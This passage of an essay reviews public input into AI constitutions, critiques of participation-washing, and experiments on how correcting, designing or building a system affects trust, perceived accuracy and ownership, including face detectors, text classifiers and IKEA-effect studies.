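This score, called group-aware consensus, had to reach about 0.723. A statement supported by 95 percent of one group and 70 percent of the other would score 0.665 and fail, while one with 86 percent support in both would score 0.74 and pass. Multiplying the groups' support lets a small group block a statement that most people like, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is only partly right to describe the process as a kind of majority rule. The organisers set the cut-off by adding statements until the public constitution had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own.

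They then reworded each statement as an instruction beginning "Choose the response that" and trained two models, one on the public's constitution and one on Anthropic's. During training, a model uses the constitution's principles to pick the better of two answers, and those choices guide the final model's training. The two models were otherwise the same, so the constitutions could explain any difference in behaviour.

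The public's model showed less social bias than the other model on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and did as well at mathematics and language. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused to answer. When the researchers typed in a principle from the public constitution, the public's model tended to agree with it. This shows that the training had some effect, though agreeing with a principle is much easier than acting on it.

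In a test of political opinions, the public's model matched Americans' views slightly less well than Anthropic's did, by 2 to 3 points across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the public's model declined to give an opinion more often, after the public had asked for impartiality. So the model may have been doing what participants wanted when it didn't agree with them, and anyone who inferred from the vote that it now shared their politics would have been wrong.

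The project aimed to produce a model whose "actual behavior is consistent with a public's preferences". Huang and colleagues say they had no direct measure of this or of how closely the model followed its principles, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. They don't report asking participants how well they expected the model to follow the rules, so nobody knows whether the vote made them overconfident. Later writers have sometimes credited the project with more than it measured. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) cites it as showing that public constitutions can match or exceed developers' own in legitimacy, but the published results contain no measure of legitimacy.

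### More recent exercises and experiments

In its 2025 exercise, OpenAI reported that participants agreed with its Model Spec about 80 percent of the time. To get this figure, it had a reasoning model rank the same answers that participants had ranked, according to the model's reading of the Spec. The figure therefore measures people's agreement with a model interpreting a document, not their agreement with ChatGPT. The interpreting model had also learned from human preferences in earlier training, as OpenAI acknowledges, so it may have predicted what people like without relying much on the Spec. Agreement was lowest on political content, sexual content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, where many people would most want to know whether the AI's values match their own.

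Participants also had less influence over the rules that mattered most, because OpenAI was less likely to adopt changes to rules it gave higher priority. Some of its reasons were good, since ranking single answers gives participants no occasion to consider whether a permissive rule might enable large-scale political manipulation. But a participant who knew only that OpenAI had "adopted changes" would not know whether those changes were to high-priority or low-priority rules.

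Anthropic has not made the public vote its normal way of writing rules. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) credit Anthropic staff, several Claude models and other contributors, and thank external reviewers. One reason may be that public input is hard to use. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that in the experiments OpenAI funded under its earlier Democratic Inputs programme, opinions shifted often, participants were not typical of the public, and views on polarising subjects were hard to combine.

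The best recent experiment on whether public input makes people trust the result concerns workplace policy. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) randomly varied whether 181 people gave an interview to an AI and whether they used an interactive chart of other people's views. The chart showed how strongly each interviewee would probably support a proposal, such as a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, and let users listen to the experiences behind those views. All participants faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who had used the chart saw the decisions as more legitimate than the others did, and reported more trust and understanding.

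Fulay and colleagues credit these gains to the chart, which suggests that hearing other people's reasons, as well as giving one's own, can matter for buy-in. The gains are not the same as believing that the AI is accurate. The system predicted participants' positions and gave them a button to disagree, so someone could think its prediction about them was poor and still consider the decision fair.

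Putting AI in charge of the consultation can also reduce goodwill somewhat. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 people in Germany and found an "AI penalty", meaning that people were less favourable towards a public deliberation when told it would use AI. This fits Anthis and colleagues' finding that people prefer to speak for themselves. OpenAI had a similar worry about its own exercise, that people may find a process harder to accept if they can't interpret its automated steps.

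### Participation-washing

Critics call it participation-washing when an organisation uses public involvement to make a system look more legitimate than the public's influence justifies. Mona Sloane and colleagues warned of this in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), where they distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who label data take part as workers, often without knowing it, and people who attend a workshop are consulted, but neither group has a lasting share of power. Joseph Donia and James Shaw (2021) also argued that co-design in health care, as people usually understand it, may not be able to deal with the ethical problems that AI brings.

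Researchers have since proposed ways to judge how much influence participants had. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (Delgado, 2021) sets out five dimensions for judging whether a process empowers participants. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) covers who participates at which stage, which design decisions are open to them, and how their input turns into influence. By these standards, both companies' exercises gave people a modest role. Participants chose neither the cut-off for the public constitution nor the prompts in OpenAI's study, and the companies decided what to do with the results.

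Some critics want to take the process out of the companies' hands. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly independent of AI labs and national governments. Austin (2026) complains in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that a handful of executives and officials still make the important decisions in private, despite what companies have said about democratic governance.

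People who run these exercises reply that an imperfect process is better than none and that they have been open about its flaws. The Collective Intelligence Project described its work with Anthropic as both a success and "necessarily imperfect", and hoped it would lead to many more experiments. Huang and colleagues published the votes and their code, so anyone can check which statements made it into the constitution. *Living constitutions* (2026) adds that countries building their own models can't wait for a perfect procedure, because those models may default to the norms of the leading AI companies without a deliberate constitution. It proposes marking each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined, so that people who lost an argument can see the disagreement is still on record.

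This is a good reply to anyone who would rather the companies asked nobody. It is a weaker reply to the charge of washing, which depends on what a company claims afterwards. OpenAI can honestly say that it asked a thousand people and adopted some of their suggestions. But neither company has collected the evidence about its AI's behaviour that would be needed to support the claim that the AI reflects the public's values.

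A single consultation may also not be enough to justify lasting buy-in. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that democratic legitimacy depends partly on people's ability to withdraw consent, so the public needs a way to report problems together once a system is in use. Dai (2026), in *Who is the public?*, argues that people have useful things to say about their experience of AI and that decision makers seldom listen. Such reports would also support the argument from information, because people who use a system every day come across cases that nobody thought to ask about in advance.

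### Accepting a system without believing it accurate

Suppose a woman took part in the 2023 vote and the rule she cared about most fell just short of the cut-off. She could still accept the constitution, because her vote counted as much as anyone else's and the same formula applied to every rule. She can check most of this herself using the published votes. But only tests on held-out scenarios could show her how often the model follows the rules that were adopted.

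A participant might reasonably accept a system she expects to be wrong quite often, if she can complain about its mistakes and the alternative is a system that nobody outside the company influenced. Her acceptance would be unreasonable if the organisers had ignored the participants' votes, even if the model happened to behave exactly as she liked.

When many people share one system, a fair procedure can even give a participant reason to be less confident that the system will decide as she would. The food service's algorithm counted the views of donors, recipients, staff and other volunteers, so a volunteer with unusual priorities should have expected its decisions to go against her preferences regularly. If they had always matched her preferences, she would have had reason to question whether the algorithm was counting anyone else's model.

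## The view that taking part does little, or makes people more critical

People who correct an AI have to find its mistakes and spend time on them. The man with the email assistant could skim the lines of his profile that were right, but at "generous" he had to stop, work out what was wrong and think of better words. A week later he may remember that line and none of the others. If so, correcting the profile would leave him with a lower opinion of the assistant than just reading it would have.

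This explanation relies on error salience, the tendency of mistakes to stand out in memory. Suppose an AI is right in a share $a$ of cases, and each mistake weighs $w$ times as much in someone's memory as a success. The accuracy they remember is then

$$\frac{a}{a + w(1-a)}$$

An AI that is right 80 percent of the time would seem right about 73 percent of the time to someone who weighs each mistake one and a half times as much as each success. If they weighed each mistake twice as much, it would seem right about 67 percent of the time.

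The experiments on this idea used systems that find faces or sort text, and did not involve anyone's values. But unlike Fell, the experimenters could give every participant an equally accurate system. When fidelity is the same with and without participation, inflation is the difference in confidence, $C_1 - C_0$.

### Correcting a face detector

In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) asked 153 online workers to review 90 photographs in which an AI had supposedly drawn boxes around the faces. The experimenters had drawn the boxes by hand and put mistakes in 18 of the photographs, boxing things that weren't faces or leaving faces out. All participants judged whether the boxes in each photograph were right, and about half also had to fix the mistakes by deleting boxes and drawing new ones. The experimenters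 told this group that the AI would learn from their corrections after each round of 30 photographs, and made them wait 45 seconds while it supposedly did so. They told the others only that researchers would see their answers at the end.

The AI made the same number of mistakes for everyone, but its accuracy over the three rounds either rose from 70 to 90 percent, fell from 90 to 70, or stayed at 80. Honeycutt and colleagues expected correctors to trust the AI more if it improved and less if it didn't, much as people resent a leader who ignores their advice. Instead, correctors trusted the AI less and thought it less accurate in all three cases. The test statistics imply a modest difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations on each measure. Correctors whose AI improved were more likely to agree that it had used their corrections properly than those whose AI stayed the same, but correcting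 did not seem to lower their trust any less.

Honeycutt and colleagues proposed error salience afterwards to explain a result they hadn't predicted, and they did not test what participants remembered. They also suggested that people found correcting a nuisance. That might make someone rate a system lower, but it does not readily explain why they would think it had found fewer faces. A bigger problem is that the correctors differed from the other participants both in doing more work on the mistakes and in believing the AI was learning.

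### Separating the work from the belief that it helps

In July 2026 the same researchers published *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), which reports an expanded version of the experiment and two new ones. The first of the three had 107 participants and used the same face detector, now with accuracy fixed at 80 percent in every round. Some participants redrew boxes, and others only said whether the detector had got each photograph right. In each group, the experimenters told some people that the AI was learning from them and the rest that their answers would go to researchers afterwards for quality control.

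Believing that the AI was learning made no significant difference to estimated accuracy, trust or perceived change. Participants who were told it was learning believed this, though not very strongly, with an average of 4.71 on a seven-point scale when asked whether it used their feedback correctly. This is some evidence against the idea that people become more confident in a system merely because they think they have shaped it, although few people probably feel attached to a face detector.

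The results on correcting the AI are weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract says that giving feedback lowered trust and perceived accuracy when there was an objectively correct answer. That was the finding in 2020, but in the expanded experiment neither difference was statistically significant. For estimated accuracy, the paper reports a p-value of 0.050, which is the chance of a difference at least this large if correcting had no effect, but its test statistic corresponds to a value nearer 0.057. The one significant difference was that correctors thought the AI had changed more for the worse over the three rounds, and it only just passed the usual threshold. With three independent measures, at least one would pass by luck about 14 percent of the time if correcting had no effect ($1 - 0.95^3 \approx 0.14$).

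| | Faces, 2020 | Faces, 2026 | Text, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 107 | 144 and 94 |
| Effect of correcting on estimated accuracy | Lower | Not significant | Not significant |
| Effect of correcting on trust | Lower | Not significant | Not significant |
| Estimates over three rounds of constant accuracy | Not reported separately | Fell | Rose |

This result does not show that the 2020 effect has disappeared. The difference in estimated accuracy was nearly as large as before, at a little under 0.4 standard deviations, and a smaller sample could explain why it missed the threshold for statistical significance. But the expanded experiment does not independently confirm the effect, because two of its four groups consist of people from the 2020 experiment.

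### When part of the feedback is opinion

The other two experiments used a simple program that classified textbook passages as history or computer science and showed the five words that had most influenced each decision. Honeycutt and colleagues had weakened it slightly by making it treat "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" as signs of history. Some participants only reviewed its output, some corrected the subject it had chosen, and some also rewrote its list of words. The experimenters told everyone who gave feedback that the program would learn from it between rounds, but it did not, and its accuracy stayed at about 80 percent.

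Neither experiment found a significant effect of feedback on trust or estimated accuracy. But on average, people thought the program became more accurate over time, whether or not they gave feedback. Those who gave none had no indication that the program would change.

The upward trend may have arisen because the later passages were easier, so the last experiment varied the order of the rounds. The trend remained but was much smaller, accounting for about 4.5 percent of the variation in estimates instead of 16.6 percent. The order may therefore have contributed, although the two experiments also had different participants, with 144 online workers in one and 94 computing students in the other.

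Participation can't have caused an error that people made without participating. If Fell had asked people for their confidence before and after the interview and found an increase, the interview might not have been the cause, because an hour spent watching an agent answer questions might have had the same effect. A rise in confidence can also be correct, as when someone raises their estimate of the program's accuracy from 65 percent to the true figure of 80 percent.

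### Correcting facts and expressing opinions

Honeycutt and colleagues think the two kinds of task produced different results because of what people were correcting. A photograph either contains a face in a certain place or it doesn't, so people who redraw boxes are fixing a faulty system's mistakes. There is no single correct list of the five most telling words, so people who rewrite the list may feel that they are making the program think more like them. They may also come to agree with the program's list, which could be why the program seemed to improve.

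This distinction matters for values. If the assistant's profile lists the wrong city for the man's sister, nothing the assistant says will persuade him that she lives there. But if it tells his sister that their mother can stay for a month, when he would have said no, he may wonder whether the assistant is right. One of Fell's participants gave up an objection to automated control of his appliances after reading his agent's answer. Once someone has accepted an answer like that, they no longer remember it as a mistake, so error salience cannot make them more critical. Error salience would therefore protect people better against an AI that gets their circumstances wrong than against one that gets their values wrong.

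The experiments don't establish this. Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge that they never varied subjectivity on its own. Unlike the face detector, the text program also gave reasons for its decisions, and its rounds had half as many items. A barely significant result in one experiment and a null result in another don't show that the two effects differ.

The text task is also only partly comparable to specifying values. People estimated how accurately the program judged whether a passage was about history, which is a matter of fact that anyone could check. Only the list of words was open to opinion, and few people care much which words are on it. By contrast, only the man can say whether he would have wanted his mother to stay.

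Two earlier experiments are hard to reconcile with the distinction. In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) asked 180 people per experiment to judge a program that sorted emails by whether they were about hockey or baseball, a task about as factual as finding faces. When the program was right only about three times in four, people who could give it feedback trusted it more, were less frustrated and were more willing to use it than people who couldn't. Those who couldn't still had to tell the researchers the correct label for every email, so they had just as much reason to notice the mistakes.

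Timing may explain part of the disagreement. Smith-Renner and colleagues told participants that the program would learn only after they had reviewed all 20 emails, so participants rated it before they could be disappointed. Timing can't explain all of it, because in 2020 correcting the face detector lowered trust even when the detector visibly improved. Effort may matter too, since confirming or changing a label takes less work than redrawing a box. When the program was more accurate, at about 95 percent, asking people to supply the important words lowered trust if the program didn't show which words it was using.

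### Which mistakes people get to see

The effect of taking part depends a lot on which cases people correct. *In Automation We Trust* (Iuzzolino, Umada and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 605 people "trained" a program to tell one breed of dog from another. They checked its labels on 25 images, watched a progress bar while it supposedly learned, then decided whether to keep or change its labels on 25 more. The program stayed the same throughout. People who had trained it only on images that most people find hard changed 22 percent of its later labels, compared with 17 percent for those who saw a random mixture and 11 percent for those who saw only easy images.

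The people who had seen the hard images were more critical, but not obviously too critical. The simulated program was wrong on about 22 percent of images across the whole collection. If the test images were typical, people trained on hard cases overrode it about as often as it erred, and people trained on easy cases half as often, though they may not have overridden it on the right images. Everyone in the experiment gave feedback, so it can't show whether giving feedback changes trust. It does suggest that whoever picks the trial questions for a preference agent has considerable influence over how far its owner will trust it, and that an owner who saw three questions about things like a nephew's train fare would trust it to a different degree than one who saw three about ageing parents.

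People must also be able to recognise a mistake. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions in science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI adviser before giving a final answer. Some advisers argued for the right answer in the first four conversations, while others always argued for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the reliable adviser 67 percent of the time and the unreliable one 21 percent. Without the answers, they could not tell the two apart, and the unreliable adviser still persuaded them 48 percent of the time.

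Jones and colleagues deliberately chose questions that people find difficult. A man correcting an agent knows whether he would lend his nephew the train fare, so on that question he is much like the participants who had seen the right answer. On subjects he has never had to think about, such as electricity tariffs, he is more like the participants who hadn't. If most of the agent's mistakes are on such subjects, he can correct it for an hour without becoming more critical of it.

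Comparison can reveal mistakes that people would otherwise miss. In *WeAudit* (2025), 45 students used a tool that shows an image generator's images for two prompts side by side and lets users report harmful results. One student saw nothing wrong with the pictures of "Pakistani people" until they appeared next to clearly better pictures of "Indian people". Four months later, 15 of the 17 students who answered a follow-up survey said the session had changed their awareness of how AI can cause harm, and about half had since looked for biases in AI systems on their own. The students who replied may have been the most interested, there was no control group, and the session began with a presentation on bias. Fell's participants, by contrast, hoped their agents would do well, and each saw only one agent.

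### Letting people change an AI's reasons

Some systems let users correct the intermediate steps behind an answer. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) studied models that identify features a person can understand, such as scaly skin, and then use them to make a prediction. Users who disagree about a feature can change its value with a slider and see whether the prediction changes. This is similar to editing a line of a profile and asking the same question again.

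In one study, 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology each judged whether ten images showed a melanoma or a harmless growth. The model was right about seven of the images. All the doctors could move the sliders, but only seven did, on 32 of the 120 judgements. Doctors agreed with the model's initial prediction on 65.6 percent of those judgements and on 81.8 percent of the rest. Furby and colleagues conclude that using the sliders brought the doctors' trust closer to the model's accuracy of 70 percent, and that those who didn't use them trusted the model too much.

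However, the doctors chose when to use the sliders, and they probably did so when they already doubted the model. In that case, using the sliders did not cause the disagreement. Furby and colleagues found the difference statistically significant, but their test treated judgements by the same doctor as if they came from different people. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of trust, because two doctors working independently may agree on most images, including some they both get wrong. There is no record of what these doctors would have said without the model, so their agreement with it could reflect shared difficulties as well as deference. Doctors who used the sliders were also about as accurate overall as those who never did (78.6 percent against 78.0).

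The opposite seemed to happen among 104 lay people who played blackjack with a model's advice. Half of them had sliders, and 23 people used them, on a total of 60 moves. Players agreed with the model on 86.7 percent of those moves and 77.1 percent of the rest, but using the sliders did not make them significantly more accurate. Furby and colleagues interpret this as a sign that intervening can lead lay people to trust a model too much, perhaps because they are more likely than experts to follow it when unsure.

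But the 86.7 percent includes moves that matched any of the model's predictions, even those it made after the player had changed its inputs. Players agreed with its initial prediction on 76.7 percent of the 60 moves, almost exactly the rate on moves where they left the sliders alone. The extra agreement came from predictions that the players had helped to produce. They may have learned something from watching the advice change, or they may have adjusted the model until it endorsed the move they wanted to make. Someone who keeps rewriting an agent's profile until it gives the answer they had in mind can easily think they have learned something when they have only made the agent agree with them.

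Even the higher figure doesn't clearly show overtrust. Some players had a model that was right 98.9 percent of the time, and others had one that was right 81.3 percent of the time. On moves where players used the sliders, they agreed with some version of the advice 95 percent of the time with the better model and 82.5 percent with the worse one. By the standard that Furby and colleagues applied to the doctors, the players' trust was about right.

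A fairer comparison includes everyone who had sliders, whether or not they used them. In that comparison, being able to change the model's reasons did not make people more inclined to follow its advice. Among players whose only other help was the list of features, those with sliders agreed with the better model on about 79 percent of moves, and those without agreed on 84.5 percent. With the worse model, the figures were about 75 percent with sliders and 74 percent without.

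## Does effort make people overvalue what they helped to make?

Fell thought the IKEA effect, in which people value things more because they made them, might explain some of the enthusiasm people felt for agents meant to speak for them. Few people would grow fond of a face detector by redrawing its boxes, though. Experiments support the effect fairly well, but they mostly measure what people would pay for a thing, and someone can be fond of an agent without thinking it accurate.

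### Boxes, origami and Lego

Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012) named the effect after the furniture company in *The IKEA Effect*, which reports four experiments on it. In the first, 52 students at an American university either assembled a plain black storage box or inspected a ready-made one, then wrote down what they would pay for it. The experimenters drew a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the box at the drawn price. Bids didn't affect the price, so participants had no reason to bid more or less than the box was worth to them. Builders bid 78 cents on average, and inspectors bid 48 cents. The box came in only one design, so the builders couldn't tailor it to their taste.

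The second experiment had 106 participants. Some folded an origami frog or crane from a sheet of instructions and bid an average of 23 cents for it. Others, who didn't know who had folded the origami or what that person had bid, offered 5 cents for the same objects. A separate group bid 27 cents for frogs and cranes made by two well-practiced research assistants. Norton and colleagues conclude that people believe their own creations rival those of experts. That goes a little beyond the evidence, because the participants who folded origami never bid on the experts' work or compared it with their own.

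Next, 118 students worked in pairs with Lego sets of 10 to 12 pieces. Some received a finished model, some built one, and some built one and then took it apart. Each student bid on their own set and their partner's, and the higher bidder paid what they had offered. Builders bid 84 cents for their own set and 42 cents for their partner's. Students with finished models bid 32 and 26 cents, and those who had taken theirs apart bid 43 and 29 cents. Only the builders' preference for their own set was statistically significant. The students who took their models apart had handled the pieces longest, so handling alone can't explain why the builders bid so much.

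In the last experiment, 39 students began assembling the storage box, but some had to stop with two steps to go. Those who finished bid \$1.46 on average, and those who stopped bid 59 cents. Norton and colleagues take this to mean that effort adds value only when it succeeds. The result does show that finishing matters, but everyone in the experiment did some building, so it doesn't show that unfinished work adds nothing. An unfinished box is also a slightly worse thing to buy, which may explain part of the difference in bids.

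If success makes people attached to what they make, then correcting a profile until the agent gives a good answer should encourage attachment, because that work always ends in success.

### Why building might raise value

One explanation is effort justification, in which people persuade themselves that whatever they worked for was worth the work. In a 1959 experiment, Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills found that women who went through an embarrassing initiation to join a discussion group liked its dull discussion more than women who joined easily. Another is that finishing something makes people feel competent, and they value the product as proof of their ability. Mochon, Norton and Ariely favour this explanation in *Bolstering and Restoring Feelings of Competence via the IKEA Effect* (2012), and found that pride helped to explain builders' higher bids.

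A third possible explanation is psychological ownership, the feeling that something is one's own, whether or not one legally owns it. People are thought to develop this feeling by controlling a thing, getting to know it well and putting something of themselves into it. A more ordinary explanation is that people who make something can make it the way they like it. If this is why they value an AI they helped to specify, they aren't making a mistake, because the AI does suit them better.

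Franke, Schreier and Kaiser (2010), in *The “I Designed It Myself” Effect in Mass Customization*, separated fit to taste from the other explanations by having 114 business students bid on identical college T-shirts. Some bid after only being shown the shirt. Others first spent more than 20 minutes copying the design with an online tool, then half of them bid on the shirt "you designed" and half on the shirt in the poster they had copied from. Students who had done no copying bid €4.75, those who copied but bid on the poster's shirt bid €5.26, and those who bid on their own copy bid €6.85. Copying raised bids significantly only when students thought of the shirt as the one they had made, so familiarity with the design and a good mood from using the tool are poor explanations. The difference between the two groups of copiers was only just statistically significant.

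The students valued the copy more even though the design was someone else's. People might likewise become attached to a profile that a language model drafted, even if they came up with little of its content.

To find out whether a feeling of accomplishment explains the effect, Franke and colleagues had 116 students either design the graphics for a pair of skis or choose from 28 professional designs. The students who designed their own graphics bid €74.42 for them, while those who chose a design bid €45.89. The first group were prouder and thought the result was closer to their taste, and both feelings predicted higher bids. They also found the process more tiring and time-consuming, but this did not predict their bids. Together with the low bids from students who built a Lego set and took it apart, this counts against the idea that people value things because of the work they put into them.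 The evidence about pride is less decisive, because the students answered the questions about it after bidding, and someone who has just picked a design from a web page has little reason to agree that they "did a good job".

Making something also seems to increase its value to the maker more when it suits their taste. When Franke and colleagues repeated the T-shirt experiment with an attractive design and a mediocre one, copying the design added €4.90 to bids for the attractive shirt but only €1.94 to bids for the mediocre one. People also bid more when they had more freedom in designing the product. In an experiment with 66 students, those who could upload pictures and draw on a watch face bid €30.34 for it, while those who could only choose from menus bid €19.21. Better fit did not fully account for the difference. By analogy, people should be most attached to an agent if they could rewrite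 its profile freely and liked its trial answers.

### How well the effect has held up

*The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication* (Sarstedt, Neubert and Barth, 2017) repeated the main comparison with 103 German students and bracelets made of small rubber bands. One group chose a ready-made bracelet and wrote an essay about it, and everyone else made their own. The experimenters told some of the makers that a start-up company would consider producing the best designs. Some of the students who were told this had to stop halfway, and others had to take their finished bracelet apart. The group averages appear in Barth's dissertation, *Selected Contributions to Psychological Ownership Research in Consumer Behavior* (2019), which reprints the study.

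| What the students did | Average bid | Feeling of ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a bracelet and wrote about it | €0.29 | 1.58 |
| Made a bracelet | €1.65 | 3.77 |
| Made one that the company might produce | €2.06 | 4.04 |
| The same, but stopped halfway | €1.53 | 2.93 |
| The same, but took it apart afterwards | €0.66 | 2.71 |

The basic effect was large. Taking the bracelet apart lowered bids significantly, as it had with Lego, but stopping halfway did not. Students with half a bracelet still bid five times as much as those who had chosen a whole one, so finishing may matter less than Norton and colleagues thought. Telling students that a company might use the design made no significant difference either. Similarly, people did not trust a face detector more when they believed that it was learning from them.

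Sarstedt and colleagues concluded that psychological ownership explains part of the effect and found no sign that pride does. They based this on a comparison of 19 students who made bracelets with 19 who didn't. Among the makers, those who felt more ownership bid more (the published figures imply a correlation of about 0.59). But among the other 19, who thought the company might produce their design, those who felt more ownership tended to bid less (a correlation of about −0.33). With so few people, the negative correlation could easily be due to chance, but a reliable mechanism should ideally show up in both groups.

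*When labor leads to persuasion* (Pelled, 2023), a University of Wisconsin dissertation, combines 55 studies with a total of 5,454 participants. In the 45 studies that measured valuation, making or designing a product raised people's valuation of it by an average of 0.57 standard deviations. If valuations follow a bell curve, the average maker values the product more than about 72 percent of non-makers do.

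The studies' results varied a good deal, and about 79 percent of that variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. By a rough calculation from Pelled's figures, the true effect in a new study could plausibly lie between slightly below zero and about 1.3 standard deviations. Publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to leave weak results unpublished, probably also inflated the average. Two standard tests found signs of it, and correcting for studies that seemed to be missing reduced the average to 0.38. That is still a real effect, but it means the average maker values the product more than about 65 percent of non-makers do, rather than 72 percent.

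Pelled found larger effects on valuation in studies where making the product had produced a stronger feeling of ownership, though only 13 studies measured this. Only four measured pride or competence, too few to rule either out. On average the effect was as strong for standard products as for customised ones, which is further evidence that fit to taste doesn't fully explain the effect. But among digital products, the average was 0.63 for those that people could customise and only 0.29 for those they could not, where the true effect could have been zero. An AI profile is digital, so people's attachment to it may depend on being able to change what it says.

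### Pictures, apps and goals made with AI

The effect seems to carry over to things people make with AI. In an online experiment with 174 people in Germany, participants valued images more highly when people had put more effort into creating them with the AI (Mehler, Ellenrieder and Buxmann, 2024, *The Influence of Effort on the Perceived Value of Generative AI*). The experiment is evidence only about attachment, since an image doesn't make decisions for its maker.

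*Vibe Interventions* (Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to specifying an AI's values. In the study, 300 people chose a goal (walking more, eating better or spending less time on screens) and answered three questions about what motivated them and what mattered to them. Then 240 of them received an app that a language model had written for their goal, and the other 60 got a standard tracking app. The model was given the answers of half of the 240. Independently of that, half of the 240 could ask for up to three revisions.

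| App | Ownership (1 to 5) | Matches how I see myself (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Generated from the goal alone | 2.88 | 4.45 |
| With revisions | 2.80 | 4.25 |
| With personal answers | 3.49 | 5.10 |
| With personal answers and revisions | 3.16 | 4.24 |

People felt more ownership of an app when the model had used their answers, although they had done no more work than people whose answers it was not given. Ahmed and colleagues infer that ownership comes from recognising oneself in the result, not from labour. The chance to revise had no detectable benefit. People who had it felt slightly less ownership, and those who had both personal answers and revisions reported the most mental effort. These comparisons were exploratory, and the drop in ownership could be chance. The generated apps showed no advantage over the standard one on any outcome the researchers had chosen in advance.

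The system also gave people good reasons to dislike revising. After each request, the model rebuilt the whole app without seeing the existing version or any earlier requests, so a second revision could undo the first. One participant liked the second version best but ended up with a later one. People who asked for three revisions thought the app matched them less well than people who asked for one (3.54 versus 4.98), probably in part because those with a poor first version asked for more changes. If the app got worse or was poor from the start, these lower ratings were accurate. The experiment therefore counts against the idea that any effort creates attachment, but it doesn't show what happens when effort visibly improves the result, as it usually did in Fell's interviews.

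Authorship made a much larger difference in Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026), *Optimized but Unowned*. The 470 participants each wrote at least 100 words about the past year. Half then wrote three personal goals, and the other half had to retype, word for word, three goals that GPT-5.2 had drafted from their reflection. The AI's goals scored higher on a standard checklist of qualities such as being specific and having a deadline. But people who wrote their own goals rated their ownership at 6.22 out of 7, against 4.19 for those who retyped the AI's. Two weeks later, 332 participants returned. Among them, 72.8 percent of those who had written their own goals said they had acted on at least two, compared with 46.6 percent of those given the AI's.

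Retyping the goals evidently did not make people feel that they had written them. This doesn't contradict the T-shirt experiment, in which copying raised bids compared with doing nothing. Chi and colleagues had no group that received the AI's goals without retyping them, so copying may have created some sense of ownership in their study too.

According to Chi and colleagues, ownership accounted for about 32 percent of the difference in whether people acted. They measured ownership before anyone had a chance to act, so acting on a goal can't have created the earlier feeling of ownership. They argue that this timing makes the direction of cause unambiguous, but a goal that someone really wants will probably both feel like theirs and get them to act. People writing their own goals could state what they wanted, while the model had to guess it from an account of their past year. Participants also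 rated whether each goal "reflects what I truly want", and those who had written their own gave an average of 6.30, against 4.92 for the others. This rating is close to a belief about how faithfully the goal represents what they want, and that belief may well have been correct. Chi and colleagues did not measure how well the goals fitted people, and they acknowledge that quality could also mean personal fit.

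### From a bid to a belief

A higher bid for an AI could reflect higher confidence or simple attachment. Suppose an assistant will answer $n$ emails, each reply that its owner would have given is worth $b$ to him, and his confidence in it is $C$. Leaving aside the cost of bad replies, his bid should be

$$\text{bid} = n\,b\,C + s$$

where $s$ is whatever he would pay just because the assistant feels like his. With 100 emails, a value of 10 cents per good reply and 60 percent confidence, he would bid \$6 with no attachment. If he bids \$8 after correcting its profile, he may now think it will be right 80 percent of the time, or he may still think 60 percent and have become \$2 fonder of it. Only the first would be a rise in confidence, and only part of that would be inflation if his corrections had improved the assistant.

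The IKEA experiments offer a little evidence about whether effort affects people's beliefs as well as their feelings. Norton and colleagues asked 14 more students to fold a crane, bid on it, and estimate what the average student would bid. They bid 19 cents and guessed 21 cents, although other people had offered only 5 cents for such work in the main experiment. So the folders probably overestimated how much other people would value their cranes. But nobody asked students who hadn't folded a crane to make the same guess, and they might have guessed too high as well. Predicting what other people will like is also different from predicting what an agent will decide.

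Attachment may not readily turn into belief. In Pelled's analysis, the effect of effort on valuation was no larger in studies where effort had a larger effect on liking, which suggests that even these closely related reactions can vary separately. Pelled also expects working on a text to raise people's opinion of the text more easily than it changes their attitudes to the argument. People tend to believe statements that are easy to read, and piecing a text together interrupts the reading. Correcting a profile could similarly make people less inclined to believe it, if the work makes the profile feel less natural.

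An experiment adapted from the T-shirt design could separate attachment from inflation. Researchers would draft a profile of each person from a questionnaire and build an agent from it. Half the participants would read their profile, and the other half would follow instructions to assemble it from its sentences without changing any words. Because researchers would build all the agents in the same way, average fidelity should be the same in both groups. Participants would then bid on their agent and predict how many of 20 held-out scenarios it would decide as they would, and they would be paid for accurate predictions. If assembling the profile raised bids but not predictions, effort would have created only attachment. If it also raised predictions, that increase would be inflation, because the work had added no information.

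Attachment could make people rely too much on an agent even if it didn't change their predictions about it. For example, a man who is fond of his assistant might let it reply to his sister even though he correctly believes it gets only six replies in ten right. The experiment should therefore also offer people the chance to let the agent act for them, and record whether those who assembled its profile accept more often.

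## Does a feeling of control raise confidence when the control is slight or unreal?

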